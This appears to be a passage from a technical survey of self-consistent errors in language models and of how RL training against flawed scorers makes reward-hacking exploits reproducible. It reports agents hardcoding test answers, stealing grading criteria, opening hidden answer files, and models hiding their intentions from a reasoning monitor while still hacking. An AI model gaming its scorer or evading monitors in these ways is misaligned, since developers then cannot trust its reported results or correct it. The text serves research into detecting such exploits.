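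Very accurate models can also repeat most of the errors they still make. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests. GPT-5 answered 98.8% correctly on the first attempt. Voting over five answers made no meaningful difference, because when a model missed a question, it typically missed it all five times. GPT-5 missed about 12 questions, so even if it repeated every error, a unanimous answer would be wrong only about 1% of the time. A developer could reasonably trust those answers because the model is so accurate on such questions, but the agreement adds almost no further reason to trust them, since right and wrong answers are both nearly always unanimous.

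How often wrong answers repeat varies widely with the task. Pawar and colleagues took prompts on which a model had given false or unsupported information and counted how often all its samples fell into one meaning group. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. They grouped samples by the similarity of their embeddings, which barely change when a summary attributes one company's revenue to another. Ten summaries with ten different mistakes could therefore form a single group, so the 99% is only an upper limit on how often the same mistake recurred. It is still the relevant figure for a developer who groups answers this way, because the check would have passed all the summaries that formed a single group.

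### Why a model repeats a mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces, but they didn't test either idea. Liu found some support for the first by reading the GPQA questions on which four models from different developers all chose the same wrong answer. The models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb. In one case they reported a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default, and in another they linked an absorption line to the astronomical source it most often indicates. We would expect this from models that learned from the same textbooks, but confirming that cause would require an experiment that changed the training data.

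On multiple-choice questions, a model may also be biased toward certain positions. Ding tested this by shuffling the options. GPT-4.1 chose the same content across orders on only 56% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. So on some questions, the 50 samples had agreed more on a letter than on an answer. A developer can easily expose this bias by changing the order of the options from one sample to the next, because samples that agree only on a letter will then give different answers. Reasoning models may be less prone to this bias. In Ku's experiments, shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on accuracy, even for two small models that got only about 60% of the questions right.

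A third proposed cause is training on human preferences. Ding suggests that it can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this on GPT-4.1. The closest evidence covers a single model family, derived from Mistral-7B, which Nakkiran and colleagues found became overconfident during preference training. They measured overconfidence in general, not how often the model repeated a particular error.

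Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, which found that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match, is better controlled. For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, Althoubi calculates the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples match:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six wrong samples split four, one and one, this is $12/30=0.4$. With reasoning on, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the eight-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. It rose in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size, by a median of 0.13.

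Part of that increase could have come from a difference in the problems compared, since a reasoning model makes errors on fewer and probably harder ones. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems, by a median of 0.12. The experiment can't show whether post-training has the same effect, because both modes had the same training.

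A model's answers can agree on a wrong value before the model has settled on it. To save tokens, a developer can interrupt a reasoning model at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop once several of these interim answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines 134 cases in which a seven-billion-parameter model's interim answers agreed on a wrong value. Two annotators judged that the model had settled on that value in only a quarter of the cases. They judged that it had not yet reached a conclusion in 57%, and that the agreement came from the format of the request in the other 19%. In most of these cases, letting the model finish might have changed the answer. Interim answers all come from one chain of thought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples.

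### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the mistakes that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The method in the last row of their table uses this difference. The second model reads the first one's answer, and a classifier scores the answer using the second model's internal state. The final score is a weighted average of that score and one based on the first model's internal state.

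The second model's size mattered more than its family. A classifier trained on science questions detected Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on such questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a three-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 for Qwen and 0.845 for Llama. Adding a model with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a more knowledgeable model, and a developer whose policy is already the strongest model available would not get that part of the benefit.

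Liu compared final answers instead of internal states. A panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) independently answered each problem once, and Liu used the panel's majority answer to choose among 12 candidates from Qwen3-235B. This gave 56.7% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the same as a perfect selector and 20 points more than a vote among the candidates. On GPQA it gave 35.9%, only 2.6 points more than the vote.

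The panel's unanimous answers were very reliable in mathematics. All four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. They never agreed on a wrong answer to any of 60 AIME problems, although the panel's most common answer was wrong on 30% of the 2024 problems and 57% of the 2025 ones. On GPQA, the models agreed on 26 of 198 questions, and only 20 of those answers (76.9%) were right. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, 70.2% of unanimous answers were right.

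The multiple-choice results are somewhat doubtful. The panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of its members, scored 63% in Ding's test on a subset of them. A problem with the prompts or the grading could explain the gap, and it would also distort the count of shared errors.

#### Two ways to share an error

Liu's model of the panel separates the chance that all the members are wrong from the chance that they then choose the same wrong answer. Let each of $M$ models have accuracy $a$, let the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, and let $s$ be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one most tempting wrong answer. All $M$ models agree on that answer with probability

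$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the probability that every model is wrong. For four models with 70% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5, it is 12.3%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. All four agree on the tempting answer 0.8% of the time if it accounts for half of each model's errors, and 8.1% of the time if it accounts for 90%. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to judge how far to trust a unanimous panel.

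The answer format strongly affects $s$. Wrong answers can vary widely on the AIME, but a four-option question allows only three, one of which is often a deliberate trap. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions and found that models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The two worst models scored below 60%, which would have hurt the vote even without shared errors.

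The 87% should be compared with the result expected from chance. Two models that choose at random among three wrong options match a third of the time. But if the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would give 67% when two models fail and 63% when three fail, and the share is always 100% when only one fails. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair because they referred to a document that the models never received.

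Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models does include a baseline. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Ding expected 27% to 38%, based on how often each model chose each letter. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, which missed only 12 of the same questions as GPT-4.1.

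With true-or-false claims, two models that are both wrong have to agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. If the two models in a pair accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

At $p_1=p_2=0.2$, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, when the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal states. The measured rates were 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the internal states, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same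 family. Choosing more accurate models would help more than choosing models from different families.

#### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | Answer format | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Short text | Of one model's self-consistent errors, those that a second model also makes consistently | 9.6% |
| Liu | Whole number | Of all problems, those on which four models agree on a wrong answer | 0% |
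| Liu | Four options | The same | 3.0% |
| Ding | Four options | Of questions that two models both get wrong, those on which they choose the same option | 50–71% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | How often failing models choose the same wrong option | 87% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false | Of all false claims, those that two models from different families both accept | About 9% |

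The percentages have different denominators. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, which is 71%, but those 10 were only 22% of the 46 questions they had in common. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is low partly because it counts only cases where the second model gave the first model's wrong answer in every sample. The second model was also five times larger, so it probably knew some of the answers that the first model didn't.

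Format and denominator don't fully explain how often a panel agrees on a wrong answer. Liu's panel did so on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions but only 3.0% of the GPQA questions, even though MMLU-Pro's ten options should scatter errors more than GPQA's four. The members also agreed much more often on MMLU-Pro in general, on nearly half of the questions, which left more room for unanimous mistakes.

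The most useful number for a developer is the share of agreed answers that are wrong. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%), and both were wrong on 6 to 10 of those. So between a fifth and nearly half of the agreed answers were wrong. The questions were hard and had only four options each; agreement on a long numerical answer would be much stronger evidence that the answer is right.

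Asking the opposite question can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false claim with a true opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, both also accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true claim, so its two answers were consistent and this check could not detect its error.

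### The ceiling when every model fails

If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no vote or other rule that returns one of their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of such questions the co-failure rate, $\beta$. The pool's accuracy under any such rule therefore cannot exceed $1-\beta$.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine this rate, $\beta$. For example, models A, B and C could each be wrong on half the questions in two different ways. In the first case, only A and B miss one quarter of the questions, only A and C miss another, only B and C miss a third, and no model misses the rest. In the second case, all three models miss one quarter, only A misses another, only B misses a third, and only C misses the rest. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so every pairwise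 correlation is zero. But $\beta$ is 0 in the first case and 25% in the second.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a co-failure, since the grader would mark every correct answer wrong.

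The question format again made a large difference. For each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen removed the options from the questions and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers. Every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Lucky guesses probably explain most of the change. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about 3 in 10 million.

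Multiple choice therefore makes failing models more likely to choose the same wrong answer, but makes it less likely that all of them fail. So a $\beta$ near zero on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that agreement is trustworthy there. A high $\beta$ on open-ended questions does less harm to an agreement check if the wrong answers differ, because the developer sees the disagreement.

A low $\beta$ also doesn't mean that a developer can tell which model is right. On MATH-500, the best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, while 94.8% were solved by at least one model. On an easier mix of benchmarks, Chen trained systems to predict from the question which of 15 models to use, and they captured almost none of the possible gain. On that mix, simple votes among three of the 15 models were on average 2 points less accurate than the best of the three, and on harder questions they were 10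 points less accurate.

### From repeated errors to repeated exploits

None of these rates can be used to estimate how often a model will repeat an exploit, which depends on the task and on what training has rewarded. An exploit exists only because of a flaw in a particular scorer, whereas a wrong answer about chemistry is wrong under any scorer. For example, GPT-4.1's results on GPQA can't be used to estimate how often a coding model will store the expected test results in a table.

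A model from another company might be less useful for catching a factual error than for catching a trick that works only on the first company's private reward model. Misconceptions can reach every developer's models through the same books and websites, but such a trick can't spread that way. The difference would disappear if the trick were obvious from the task, as special-casing visible tests often is, or if both companies trained against scorers with the same weakness.

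Repeated sampling has the same limit for exploits as for errors, and a misconception shared by a model and its grader can turn an ordinary error into an exploit. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded GPT-4.1's answers by solving the questions itself. On the 10 questions where both models favored the same wrong option, the grader would usually give the wrong answer full marks. GPT-4.1 would score highly because of a flaw in the grader, without any search or training against it, and new seeds for either model would seldom change the result.

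## How training makes an exploit reproducible

Training against a flawed scorer can make a policy repeat an exploit as consistently as a misconception it learned from a textbook, even if it hardly ever produced the exploit at first. Best-of-N selects among samples without changing the policy, so a rare exploit stays rare and fresh samples disagree with it. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs the scorer rewards, so an exploit can become the policy's usual answer.

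### A frequency screen before, during and after training

Suppose a prompt has an exploit with probability $p$ and a correct answer with probability $c$. The scorer gives both full marks and everything else zero. Ideal training with a penalty on KL divergence multiplies the weight of every rewarded output by the same factor $w$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The exploit's new probability is

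$$p'=\frac{wp}{w(p+c)+(1-p-c)}$$

A weaker penalty allows a larger $w$. In the table, $p$ starts at 0.001, and the screen requires an output to appear five times in 1,000 samples. The policy solves one of the two prompts 2% of the time and never solves the other.

| Stage | $w$ | Solvable prompt: correct answer | Solvable prompt: exploit | Exploit passes the screen | Unsolved prompt: exploit | Exploit passes the screen |
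|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| During | 10 | 17% | 0.8% | 92% | 1.0% | 97% |
| After | 10,000 | 95% | 4.7% | over 99.99% | 91% | over 99.99% |

The screen fails early, when the exploit makes up only about 1% of the samples. On the solvable prompt, a majority vote would still return the correct answer after training, because that answer remains 20 times as common as the exploit. On the unsolved prompt, the exploit is the only rewarded answer, so it wins the vote too.

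Real models show increases of this kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of tool-use tasks on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and its sibling R1-Zero, which DeepSeek tuned with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Other differences between the two models may have contributed. In *Countdown-Code*, the reward hacking rate of Qwen3-8B on a standard set of programming problems was 3% after fine-tuning on example solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning. The model had earned reward by overriding the checking code in a number puzzle, but on the programming problems it used a different exploit and wrote the visible tests' answers into its programs.

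### Which exploit grows first

Lyu and colleagues set out to predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A pattern can gain from this only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Their measure, exposure, combines the two:

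$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, 256 in these experiments, and $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit the pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

The researchers planted 14 patterns of junk answer in the fine-tuning data for three starting policies. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This let the researchers separate how often a policy wrote a pattern from how often a judge accepted it.

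The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of responses that were wrong, followed the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first pattern to meet this threshold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. Exploitation rose with dose, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance. In the runs with the four main judges, it occurred in none of 112 combinations of run and pattern at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%.

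Planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect by accident. Six further runs therefore planted only two patterns each, in a total of 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one setting, a false claim of authority appeared in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. An unsupported assurance of correctness appeared in 0.6% of responses and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The claim of authority became the first exploit. In another setting, the assurance became the first exploit although the policy had been writing the other pattern more often, and the judge accepted that other pattern only 30% of the time. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

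#### From a few hundred rewards to a habit

Before its exploitation began, each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. A pattern with twice the exposure collects rewards about twice as fast, and it took off in about half as many steps. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve gives the step at which exploitation begins as roughly

$$t\approx\frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

If an exploit has probability 0.001 and the judge always accepts it, its exposure is 0.26, and extrapolating the curve gives a takeoff at about 1,100 steps. The runs lasted 300 steps, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Still, the estimate suggests that an exploit rare enough to fail a frequency screen may only need a longer run to take off.

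Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a share $q$ of eight responses earns the reward, each rewarded response receives a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones, so the push is 1.9 on hard prompts and 0.7 on easy ones. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. One that the judge accepts half the time would therefore gain on the hard prompts and lose on the easy ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the contrast.

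Blocking the leading exploit gave little protection. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited, another pattern began to spread rapidly, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In several other runs, a second pattern displaced the first during training because the judge accepted it more often. A policy's usual exploit can therefore change from one checkpoint to the next.

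### Wrong answers that work on many prompts

All of those patterns could earn a reward on any mathematics problem, because none contained a solution. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined how much this generality matters, using a model small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. The model answered each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a two-digit string, and the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's total number of errors the same.

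Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. Ideal training would leave that share unchanged, as in the table above, where the exploit and the correct answer grow in proportion. Actual training reduced it to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and left it at 16.0% when one wrong answer was accepted on every problem. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, so the universal answer didn't reliably grow at this learning rate. At the next higher rate, its share grew in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while the share of the narrow wrong answers still shrank. Some larger learning rates amplified the narrow answers too, but the universal answer did better in every setting where training converged.

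The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others, and if the checker rejects it, training makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems on which the checker accepted a wrong answer no longer mattered.

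They also compared two repairs that removed equally many of the checker's errors. Removing the universal wrong answer led to higher true accuracy than removing scattered errors, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at another. The checker's reward stayed high after both repairs, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the worse result.

A universal exploit is the hardest kind for a resampling check to catch, because it earns the policy reward under any seed, wording or task. Writing the visible tests' answers into a program is one such exploit, although the resulting text differs from task to task. The multiplication experiments used the same string throughout, and it is still unclear whether an exploit whose text varies by task grows in the same way.

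### How often agents repeat an exploit across runs

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 reward hacked in 30% of runs on METR's research-engineering suite, compared with 0.7% on the broad suite of software tasks. METR repeated one optimization task under several prompts. According to the table that Rogero reprints, the rate on that task stayed at 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat. It was still 70% when the prompt explained that shortcuts would hold back research on Alzheimer's disease.

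Later models have similar rates on some tasks. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a test suite called MirrorCode. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had run in its standard setup. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks had involved cheating. Another run of any of those tasks would very probably have produced more cheating.

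These rates include all kinds of reward hacking, but two exploits don't necessarily match under a resampling check. For instance, Opus 4.6 tried various ways to steal the grading criteria.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the public test score but not performance on hidden data. Judge models classified 57.1% of the decisions on these runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% by agent and from 16.3% to 82.5% by task. Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. An agent that takes a shortcut in 82.5% of independent runs will take it in a majority of five runs 96% of the time. But many agents took the shortcut in only some runs with the same task structure, so repeating the run would often have produced a disagreement worth investigating.

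### Repetition within one trajectory

An agent can also fall into a habit without any change to its weights. Roth and colleagues hid a file containing the answer to a word-guessing game and had three models play 20 series of ten games each, with memory of the earlier games in each series. The models often played several games before opening the file, but after opening it once, they almost always opened it again. Two other models never opened it in this setting.

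The obvious explanation is memory, since a model that has found the file knows where to look next time. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, because a series that contains one hack is more likely to be one in which the model was already inclined to hack. Either way, answers from one continuing session are not independent samples. An agent that finds the file in game four and uses it from then on will cheat in seven games out of ten, even if it would seldom cheat in the first game of a new series. Each resample should therefore start in a fresh context with the files and the rest of the environment reset, although this will not remove a habit that training has put into the weights.

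### Sampling from the reference model

Since training has changed the policy's probabilities, a developer could draw the resamples from the reference model instead and accept the trained policy's answer only if the reference model also gives it often enough. On the solvable prompt in the table, requiring at least five appearances in 1,000 reference samples would exclude the exploit 99.6% of the time and almost always keep the correct answer, however far training had gone.

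The evidence for this is indirect. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 samples from the policy before reinforcement learning were enough to identify every pattern that could become common during training. Li and colleagues relied on the reference model in a related way, using a strong penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point. In the condition where each wrong answer worked on one problem, training without the penalty removed those wrong answers. The penalty brought their share back up to its starting level and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, so relying on the reference model made the results worse in this condition.

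Reference sampling fails if the reference model cannot do the task. Suppose it gives the correct answer once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to 90%. The correct answer would almost never appear five times in 1,000 reference samples, so the screen would reject the improvement that training was meant to produce. A lower threshold would also admit equally rare exploits.

The reference model may also already produce the exploit. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, every pattern that became much more common during training made up at least 0.75% of the starting policy's responses. If a developer grouped responses by pattern, each of these would pass the five-in-1,000 screen at least 87% of the time before reinforcement learning began. The researchers had planted the patterns, but ordinary development can also introduce them. Rogero describes how an OpenAI reward model for a "nerdy" personality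 gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Outputs from the resulting models then went into the fine-tuning data for new ones, and several versions of ChatGPT acquired the habit. A reference model from a later generation would have had it from the start.

A reference model that cannot solve the task may still help detect exploits. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the directions in a base model's internal activations that correspond to concepts such as taking a shortcut with the equivalent directions after reinforcement learning. They were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. A developer with access to both models' internals can therefore build a detector from the reference model and apply it to the trained policy.

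### Comparing separately trained policies

If an exploit arose by chance in one training run, a policy from another run might not have it. The developer could then train two policies with different seeds and accept an answer only if both gave it.

Separate training runs do differ, at least in when reward hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs of reinforcement learning on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's responses were reward hacks. Between groups of five complete runs with the same settings, median onset differed by an average of 23.5%. Comparing a run that has passed onset with one that has not could expose the exploit. Once both runs have passed onset, both policies usually hack, and their results may agree.

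The flaw is in the scorer, so separate runs can easily find the same one. Lyu and colleagues trained two policies with different seeds in each of their three settings that had two planted patterns. In all three, both policies exploited the same pattern first. By the end of training, the two policies in one setting had settled on different patterns, so comparing them would have revealed a disagreement. In another, both had switched to the same second pattern. The nine cases of exploitation in the runs with the main judges also involved only four of the 14 patterns.

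Training the second policy against a different scorer should help more than changing the seed. When Lyu and colleagues used two judges with the same three starting policies and hard prompts, exploitation occurred in all three runs with one judge and in only one run with the other. A second scorer doesn't help if the same exploits work on it. Training a second policy also takes considerable compute. The 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 hours each, for models with at most four billion parameters, and retraining a leading commercial model would take far more.

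### Watching for answers that become more common

A developer who keeps samples from throughout training can look for answers whose frequency has risen sharply. Deng and colleagues found that early frequency alone was a poor predictor of onset, because some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach it than policies that rarely hacked. This is consistent with the success of exposure, which compares patterns within one run, because Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training settings. In their runs, using more responses per prompt or putting easier problems first could make onset happen earlier.

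One of their loopholes let a program earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts, and few had the expected outputs hardcoded. Hardcoded programs later came to dominate training, and a developer who had watched only the most common kind of failure at the start would have missed them.

Training is supposed to make correct answers more common, so rapid growth alone is not a sign of an exploit. On the solvable prompt in the table, the exploit rises from 0.1% to 4.7% and the correct answer from 2% to 95%. Both become about 47 times as common, so the developer can't tell them apart by their growth rates.

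Growth across unrelated prompts is more informative. Different mathematics problems usually have different answers, so a response that becomes more common on hundreds of them probably doesn't solve any. That test would catch a contentless response or a stock assurance of correctness, but it would also flag harmless changes of format. It would miss programs with stored outputs unless the developer grouped them by method, since the stored values differ from task to task. Lyu and colleagues, like Deng and colleagues, tracked exploits with detectors built for loopholes they already knew about. Someone would have to recognize an unfamiliar exploit as a category before it could be tracked this way.

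If a detector exists, the developer can also act before training. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger one would start exploiting loopholes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs. They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, these delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings, and the policies wrote slightly more correct programs before onset. The loopholes remained open, so the delay allowed more useful learning but did not remove the incentive to exploit them.

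Adding the detector to the reward gives the policy a second scorer to exploit. Rogero cites experiments that penalized models when a monitor flagged their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Penalizing every answer that spreads too quickly could similarly produce exploits that vary too much for the detector to count them as the same answer.

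## Using agreement as the training reward

A developer without a reliable scorer can still measure how often a model's answers agree, and several research groups have used that agreement as the reward in training. The check then becomes part of the objective, so training reinforces whatever increases agreement, whether or not the answers are correct.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a simple version called Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, they drew 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems from the current policy. They took the most common final answer to a problem as its label and gave each response $y$ the reward

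$$r(y)=\mathbf{1}\bigl(a(y)=a_{\text{maj}}\bigr)$$

where $a(y)$ is the response's final answer and $a_{\text{maj}}$ is the majority answer. Reinforcement learning then made matching responses more probable. The method needs no answer key and costs about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning, which also draws many answers per problem.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With every collection, training on agreement raised accuracy to a peak of roughly double the original model's. With two of them, that peak matched the one reached by training on true answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy first rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed.

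As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem and surrounded that answer with stray words such as "espionage". The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

### Why a fixed answer earns full reward

Suppose answer $j$ to a problem has probability $p_j$. With many samples, the majority label is the most probable answer, so the average reward is $\max_j p_j$. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

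The two hypothetical questions used earlier to explain majority voting show the consequences of rewarding agreement. On the scattered question, the correct answer is the most likely one, with probability 0.4. On the trap question, the correct answer has probability 0.3, while a wrong answer has probability 0.5. The last row of the table assumes that "1" is the wrong answer to both questions.

| Policy | Average reward | Average accuracy |
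|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 35% |
| Always gives each question's initial majority answer | 1 | 50% |
| Always answers correctly | 1 | 100% |
| Answers 1 to both questions | 1 | 0% |

Early gains come from the step from the first row to the second, as the model learns to give in one attempt the answer that a vote would have chosen. After that, the last three policies all receive the same reward. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training will probably move toward the fixed answer when that is easier to learn than solving the problems.

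A penalty on KL divergence favors the second policy over the fourth, but only slightly at the strength they used, 0.001. If the original model answered 1 to a question with probability 0.01, always answering 1 requires a divergence of at least $\ln 100 = 4.6$, which reduces the reward by 0.0046. Always giving an answer that had probability 0.5 reduces it by 0.0007. The difference is tiny compared with the gain of 0.5 or more that either policy gets from complete agreement.

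Agreement also stops being a useful check before accuracy falls. On the trap question, the untrained model's samples agree only half the time, which a developer could take as a warning. Under the second policy, the model is more accurate on average, but its samples always agree on both questions, so its wrong answer to the trap question is now a self-consistent error.

### Correct reasoning followed by a zero

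In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen2.5 model for matching the majority of 16 answers to science problems. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems.

At step 846, the model had to calculate how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. It found the correct amount, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Every sampled response to these problems gave 0 as the final answer, so each received the full reward.

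New samples from this model would agree perfectly, even under most rewordings of the prompt, so the answer would pass a majority vote, a frequency screen and a semantic entropy check. A developer could detect the problem without an answer key, either by comparing answers to unrelated questions, which should rarely all be 0, or by comparing the model's reasoning with its final answer. The second comparison would not work for the model that wrote stray words around its 1.

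But these comparisons catch only the last stage. If the model settles on a different wrong answer for each question and writes reasoning that supports it, its outputs look normal.

### When the collapse comes

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards that a model can generate without answer keys, including majority voting and measures of the model's confidence. The experiments varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per problem, the size of each update and the KL penalty. In nearly every setting, accuracy rose and then fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed at roughly 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, while rewarding low entropy often led the model to pad its text with repeated tokens.

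The theory of He and colleagues describes how rewarding agreement increases it. Only the majority answer earns a reward, so an ideal update with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Real updates also raise the odds, but by less. When the team trained a model on single problems with 1,024 samples per step, the majority answer to one problem rose from 13% of the samples to 39% by step 10 and 99.8% by step 50.

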